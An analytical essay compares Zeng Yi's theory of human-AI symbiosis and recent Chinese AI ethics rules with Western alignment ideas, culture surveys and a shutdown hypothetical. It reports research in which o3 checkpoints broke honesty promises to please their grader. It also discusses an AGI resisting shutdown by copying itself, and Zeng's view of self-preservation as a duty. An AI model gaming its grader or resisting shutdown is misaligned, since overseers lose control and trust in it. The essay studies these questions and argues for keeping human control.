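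Neither idea had much force at this stage. CSET notes that the document specifies no enforcement or punishments. Its closing articles make the committee responsible for explaining the norms and guiding their implementation, and allow other organisations to write more detailed ones.

The opening article of the 2023 initiative reuses much of the first principle, but it starts with "people-centred" and omits human-machine harmony. A later article repeats the 2021 clause on human control word for word. The reason for the omission could simply be that the initiative addresses foreign governments and much of it concerns sovereignty and equal access to technology. The language is still political, since "people-centred" was as much a slogan of the Hu years as "harmonious society".

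### What the ethics reviewers check

The April 2026 measures are the clearest test because they attach a procedure to ethical principles. Universities, companies and other bodies doing AI work that may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees. Before a project starts, its leader submits the technical plan, the data sources, an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. In the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members meet to review the project. The committee approves it, asks for changes or rejects it within 30 days, though complex cases can take longer. It generally rechecks approved projects at least once a year.

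Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, with follow-up at least every six months. They cover systems that can mobilise opinion, highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, and systems merging human and machine (人机融合) that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The industry ministry says violations can lead to penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research.

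Reviewers look at human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy, but harmony is not a listed criterion. It appears in the first article of the measures, which in Geopolitechs' translation aim to promote "fairness, justice, harmony, safety, and responsible innovation". This wording closely follows the opening of the 2021 norms. A committee could discuss relations between people and machines under well-being, but that criterion covers a project's scientific and social value and the balance of its risks and benefits. A developer would break no specific requirement by ignoring harmony, but would break one by failing to show that users can intervene in the system.

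This may be partly because controllability is easier to inspect. Reviewers can ask for a stop button, a log or an emergency plan, but nobody has proposed a comparable test for harmony. In May the government began piloting the reviews in selected provinces. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the programme.

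### Rules for living with machines

Emotional dependence is a problem in the relationship between a person and a machine, so human-machine harmony might have covered it, but China now regulates it under other names. Interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, limit emotional dependence and the use of personal data, Legal Daily reported that month. The market was already growing, and the maker of a full-size humanlike robot had announced more than 13,000 orders before its June launch event ended. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by the paper, said that providers must not deliberately blur the line between human and machine or design products to replace real social contact.

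The November guidelines for robot research go into more detail. A robot should carry a clear label and must not pass itself off as human. For robots meant for long-term companionship, developers should assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and build in a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. If a robot keeps learning after release, its behaviour must stay within what people can supervise, and the developers must specify which decisions need human confirmation.

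These guidelines are for researchers' reference, as People's Daily noted on 1 December, so they are less binding than the April measures. Gong Ke, a member of the national committee that drafted them, told Science and Technology Daily that they mark a move from broad principles to detailed, layered guidance. In the same article, Li Tao of Nankai University explained "people-centred" as meaning that human safety comes first when it conflicts with technical efficiency. No official text gives "harmony" an equally definite meaning.

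A robot that discloses what it is, lets users leave easily and can be stopped safely would suit an everyday idea of harmony, in which machines are pleasant and harmless to have around. It fits Zeng's theory less well, because the guidelines protect only people and let them pause or terminate a system without considering any interests it might have. That is reasonable if robots are tools, as Zeng thinks present ones are, but the guidelines do not prepare for a time when robots are no longer just tools.

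Xi discussed a subject close to Zeng's in July, when he asked how humanity should get along with machines once they begin to think. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool" under human control at all times, and that governments should keep refining their measures to prevent a loss of control. He also wanted humanity's common values to shape AI's values, and did not suggest that AI might help revise human values.

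In the speech, Xi applied the older idea of harmony among different parties to relations between countries. He said that a single string cannot make music and that AI development should be a symphony, not one country's solo. This is close to what "Harmony and Cooperation" meant in the Beijing AI Principles. He also used "symbiosis" (共生) once, in a passage on China's AI economy, to describe how different kinds of enterprises and institutions can thrive together.

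## Where symbiosis and Western alignment part

On human control, official Chinese policy is closer to the main Western accounts of alignment than to Zeng's theory. The Western accounts also differ from each other, and some allow for changing values and well-meaning AI more than Zeng suggests.

### Friendly AI, uncertain machines and Asilomar

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea of "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In his view, intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable mind could have almost any goal. Most possible goals give no special weight to people, and a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating it, because it had other uses for the same resources. Designers therefore have to get its goals right before it is too powerful to correct. This contradicts Zeng's expectation that a mind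 superior in every cognitive function will probably be superior in altruism too.

Neither 2019 text refers to Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, although the heading of the first principle includes the word 友好 ("friendly"). In his 2020 slides, Zeng lists MIRI's Friendly AI as a separate school from his own harmonious AI.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley starts from a different danger, that people will give a machine a fixed objective and leave out something they care about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Russell and three colleagues showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to a person of something the machine could do. If it acts at once, it expects E[U], the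 average over the values it considers possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, and the person allows the action only when U is positive, it expects:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +50 and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. Acting is worth 10 on average, but waiting is worth 30, because the person will stop the action if it is bad.

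The result depends on the person choosing well and the machine still being unsure of U. A machine certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off if it expects the person to make a mistake. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that a machine that has learned all it can about human preferences has no further reason to defer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state the goal more simply. Under the tenth of the 23 principles, designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems keep to human values throughout their operation. Under the sixteenth, humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. According to the institute, at least 90% of the conference participants supported each principle. The list contains no method for providing the assurance described in the tenth. It also treats two matters in Zeng's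 theory as open research questions: which values AI should have and what legal and ethical status it should get.

### Should human values change too?

Zeng wants both humans and AI to adapt, since human values change anyway. Zeng and colleagues expect people to adjust to AI's growing abilities and to the values it displays. They also want automated oversight to correct human biases as well as AI's errors.

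Western alignment can also allow present values to change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This proposal allows values to change a great deal, but only as a result of people's own reflection. Zeng's more distinctive claim is that AI should help decide the direction of change.

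Russell's work suggests a serious objection to letting human values move towards the machine's, which is that a manipulative system could then pass for a well-aligned one. A system that scores well when people are satisfied can improve its score by changing the people, and he argues that social media algorithms already do this by making users more predictable.

Much of the research on two-way alignment is about how people work with AI, so it supports Zeng less than it might seem to. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, want people to evolve alongside AI while engaging with it critically. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, treat AI as part of a person's own mind. They think safety should come from the person and the AI regulating each other, but they still leave goals and value judgments to people. They warn of "cognitive surrender",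 in which people hand over their judgment without thinking about it.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) reports the most relevant experiment, in which both partners in a collaboration could adapt, within a limit on how far behaviour could shift. Robustness in unfamiliar conditions rose by 23%, and the communication protocols that the partners developed outperformed handcrafted ones by 84%. However, the "human" partners were computer surrogates. The experiment shows that mutual adaptation can improve coordination, but not that people should revise their ideas of right and wrong.

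Chinese philosophers have made proposals closer to Zeng's. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for moving from value alignment to "value symbiosis" (价值共生), based on mutual benefit and recognition. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University, propose contracts between humans and superintelligence that give both sides obligations. When the parties conflict, the system would suspend the matter and send it to people for a decision.

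Trials with people could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could record participants' values before and after long use of an AI system, explain how the system had influenced them, and ask whether they still endorsed the changes after a period without it. If people rejected the changes once they understood them, that would support Russell's worry. But even if they welcomed every change, that wouldn't show that an AI should have a say in what people value.

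### Can concern for others replace oversight?

Zeng's premise that oversight may fail has gained support. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected. If supervisors will one day miss misbehavior, an AI that cares about people for its own reasons would be very valuable.

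Yudkowsky would agree with much of this. In 2001 he rejected the "adversarial attitude" that treats AI as an enemy to restrain, and he wanted a system that would choose to stay friendly. He and Zeng differ more over how to build one. Zeng models his approach on the evolution of empathy in mammals, but Yudkowsky thinks an artificial mind need not develop the way a mammal does.

Developers would also have to know whether they had succeeded, and a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows that this is hard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines models that learn to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs in training. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

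To tell the two apart, the researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

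A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, by different amounts.

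The percentages come from unfinished models, so they don't describe the o3 that people used. The result supports Zeng's complaint that rewarding good behaviour may produce only surface obedience, but it is also a reason for caution about his remedy. A capable system trained with an empathy reward, as his group's grid-world agents were, might learn to show whatever its grader accepts as empathy. The Asilomar principles have the same difficulty, because good behaviour in training cannot provide the assurance they require.

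Researchers could test Zeng's proposal by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train a capable model for empathy, make two copies, and lead one to believe that graders reward helping people and the other that graders reward ignoring them. If both copies helped equally often, their concern would not depend on beliefs about the grader. A large gap would be strong evidence that it does. Equal rates would still apply only to the model tested, and a superintelligence might recognise the test.

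### What people might owe an AGI

Zeng thinks AGI would have interests of its own. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which he coauthored, extends a rule of Confucius to AGI, saying that humans should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves. Humans should also respect AGI's dignity and autonomy, provided this does not harm people. The paper calls on developers to deliberately create AI with increasing levels of consciousness, arguing that a conscious system can make safer decisions because it truly understands.

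*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) takes the opposite position, that no AI system may have legal personhood and nobody should design one that deserves it. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names Russell among the endorsers.

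The ban on designing AI that deserves personhood makes sense only if such AI is possible. The declaration therefore allows for Zeng's claim that an artificial being could have moral standing, but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should avoid creating one. Avoiding such systems spares developers from having to weigh the systems' interests against human safety. But the declaration gives no guidance if someone builds one anyway, perhaps without realising it.

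A being can also have moral standing and still remain under others' control, as children do. In the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public both gave subjective experience considerable weight in judging whether a being deserves moral consideration. Yet on average both groups (224 researchers and 323 members of the public) leaned against letting AI with subjective experience act freely outside others' control, with no statistically significant difference between them.

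An accepted test for machine consciousness would clarify the dispute. The signatories need one as much as Zeng does, because without it they cannot say which designs they have forbidden.

### Switching off a harmless AGI

Suppose a shipping company uses an AGI to plan its routes. The AGI has broken no law and threatens nobody, but the company has found a cheaper system and wants to shut the AGI down permanently.

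Under the 2023 symbiosis principles, this AGI is alive. The rule against threatening the survival of AGI protects AGI as a group, so it would forbid governments from switching off every AGI to save electricity, but it does not clearly forbid a company from switching off one.

Other duties favour the AGI. The company's managers would not want their own lives ended to save money, and humans are supposed to settle conflicts with AI through empathy and altruism. The AGI's duty to protect its own existence could lead it to object, go to court or perhaps copy itself to another data centre, which would kill nobody. But it must also obey the law. If the law lets owners shut down their systems, copying itself to escape would be illegal, and the AGI could then lose its protection through a legal decision not to keep it alive. Zeng and his coauthors want humans and AI to write new laws for such cases,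 so the 2023 text alone does not settle this case.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* requires that operators be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and it bars developers from building systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. If it were in force, a company would be allowed to switch off its AGI for any reason.

Russell's machine would normally accept the decision too, because its only aim is to satisfy human preferences and it treats the order to stop as information about them. He regards self-preservation as a hazard, since a machine with almost any goal can reason that being turned off would make it fail. Zeng makes self-preservation a duty, which is probably their sharpest practical difference.

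A permanent off-switch could wrong an AGI that had interests. But the example assumes that the AGI is harmless. A real company would have to infer this from the system's behaviour, and the o3 results show how behaviour can mislead. If the AGI is allowed to resist shutdown until someone proves it dangerous, a single misjudgment could be irreversible. A mistaken shutdown is easier to undo, at least if the company keeps a complete copy it can restart.

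This favours keeping the switch in all cases and basing any protection for AGI on limits to how people use the switch. A law could, for example, require the company to store the system or to justify deleting it. Zeng could accept this, since his later work leaves the ultimate decision to humans. The signatories might still object that giving the AGI a right to a hearing, even without a veto, is a step towards personhood.

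### How far the divide is cultural

Some scholars trace these disagreements to culture. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) contrasts Western fears of AI as a dangerous new species with traditions in which powerful beings arrive without causing catastrophe. He writes that Confucian thinkers see power as safe when it is part of a moral order. But stories about spirits or sages are not evidence of how software will behave, and Younas also finds that AI principles from around the world converge on topics such as safety and accountability.

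*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. Each respondent read about one of six future systems, such as a home manager or a wildlife monitor, and described their ideal version. The table gives average scores. "Capacity to influence" combines nine choices, such as between AI with and without autonomy. Effect size (η²) is the share of variation in answers associated with group membership.

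| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection, 1–5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Preferred capacity to influence, 1–2 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The groups differed most over what AI should be like. About 82% of the Chinese respondents preferred AI with feelings, against 24% of the European Americans, and 52% of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to interact with people on its own terms, against 20% of the European Americans. These answers fit Zeng's idea of AI as a partner. But group membership accounted for only 5% of the variation in answers about control, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale, so the Chinese respondents evidently wanted control of AI as well as a connection with it.

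The samples were small. The Chinese respondents were younger and more often male, but the differences in answers remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The questions were about useful products, so the answers may not apply to superintelligence.

Other surveys are consistent with this pattern but do not fully test it. Setionago (2025), in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, reports that East Asian participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Western participants did. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, though students with this view could still want strict control of AI.

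In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2026) polled 1,004 likely voters as part of its campaign. About 80% wanted humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. None of the options resembled symbiosis, and someone who agrees with Zeng could easily have chosen the first.

Positions on alignment don't divide neatly by country either. Yang and colleagues expect a symbiotic society but reserve final authority for humans, as Chinese official texts do. In the West, the declaration's signatories complain of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity, a goal that goes further than anything Zeng proposes. Culture may help explain why partnership with AI appeals to more people in China, but it explains much less about people's views on who should be able to shut AI down. A better test would present the shipping company's case to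 matched samples of AI researchers and the public in both countries.
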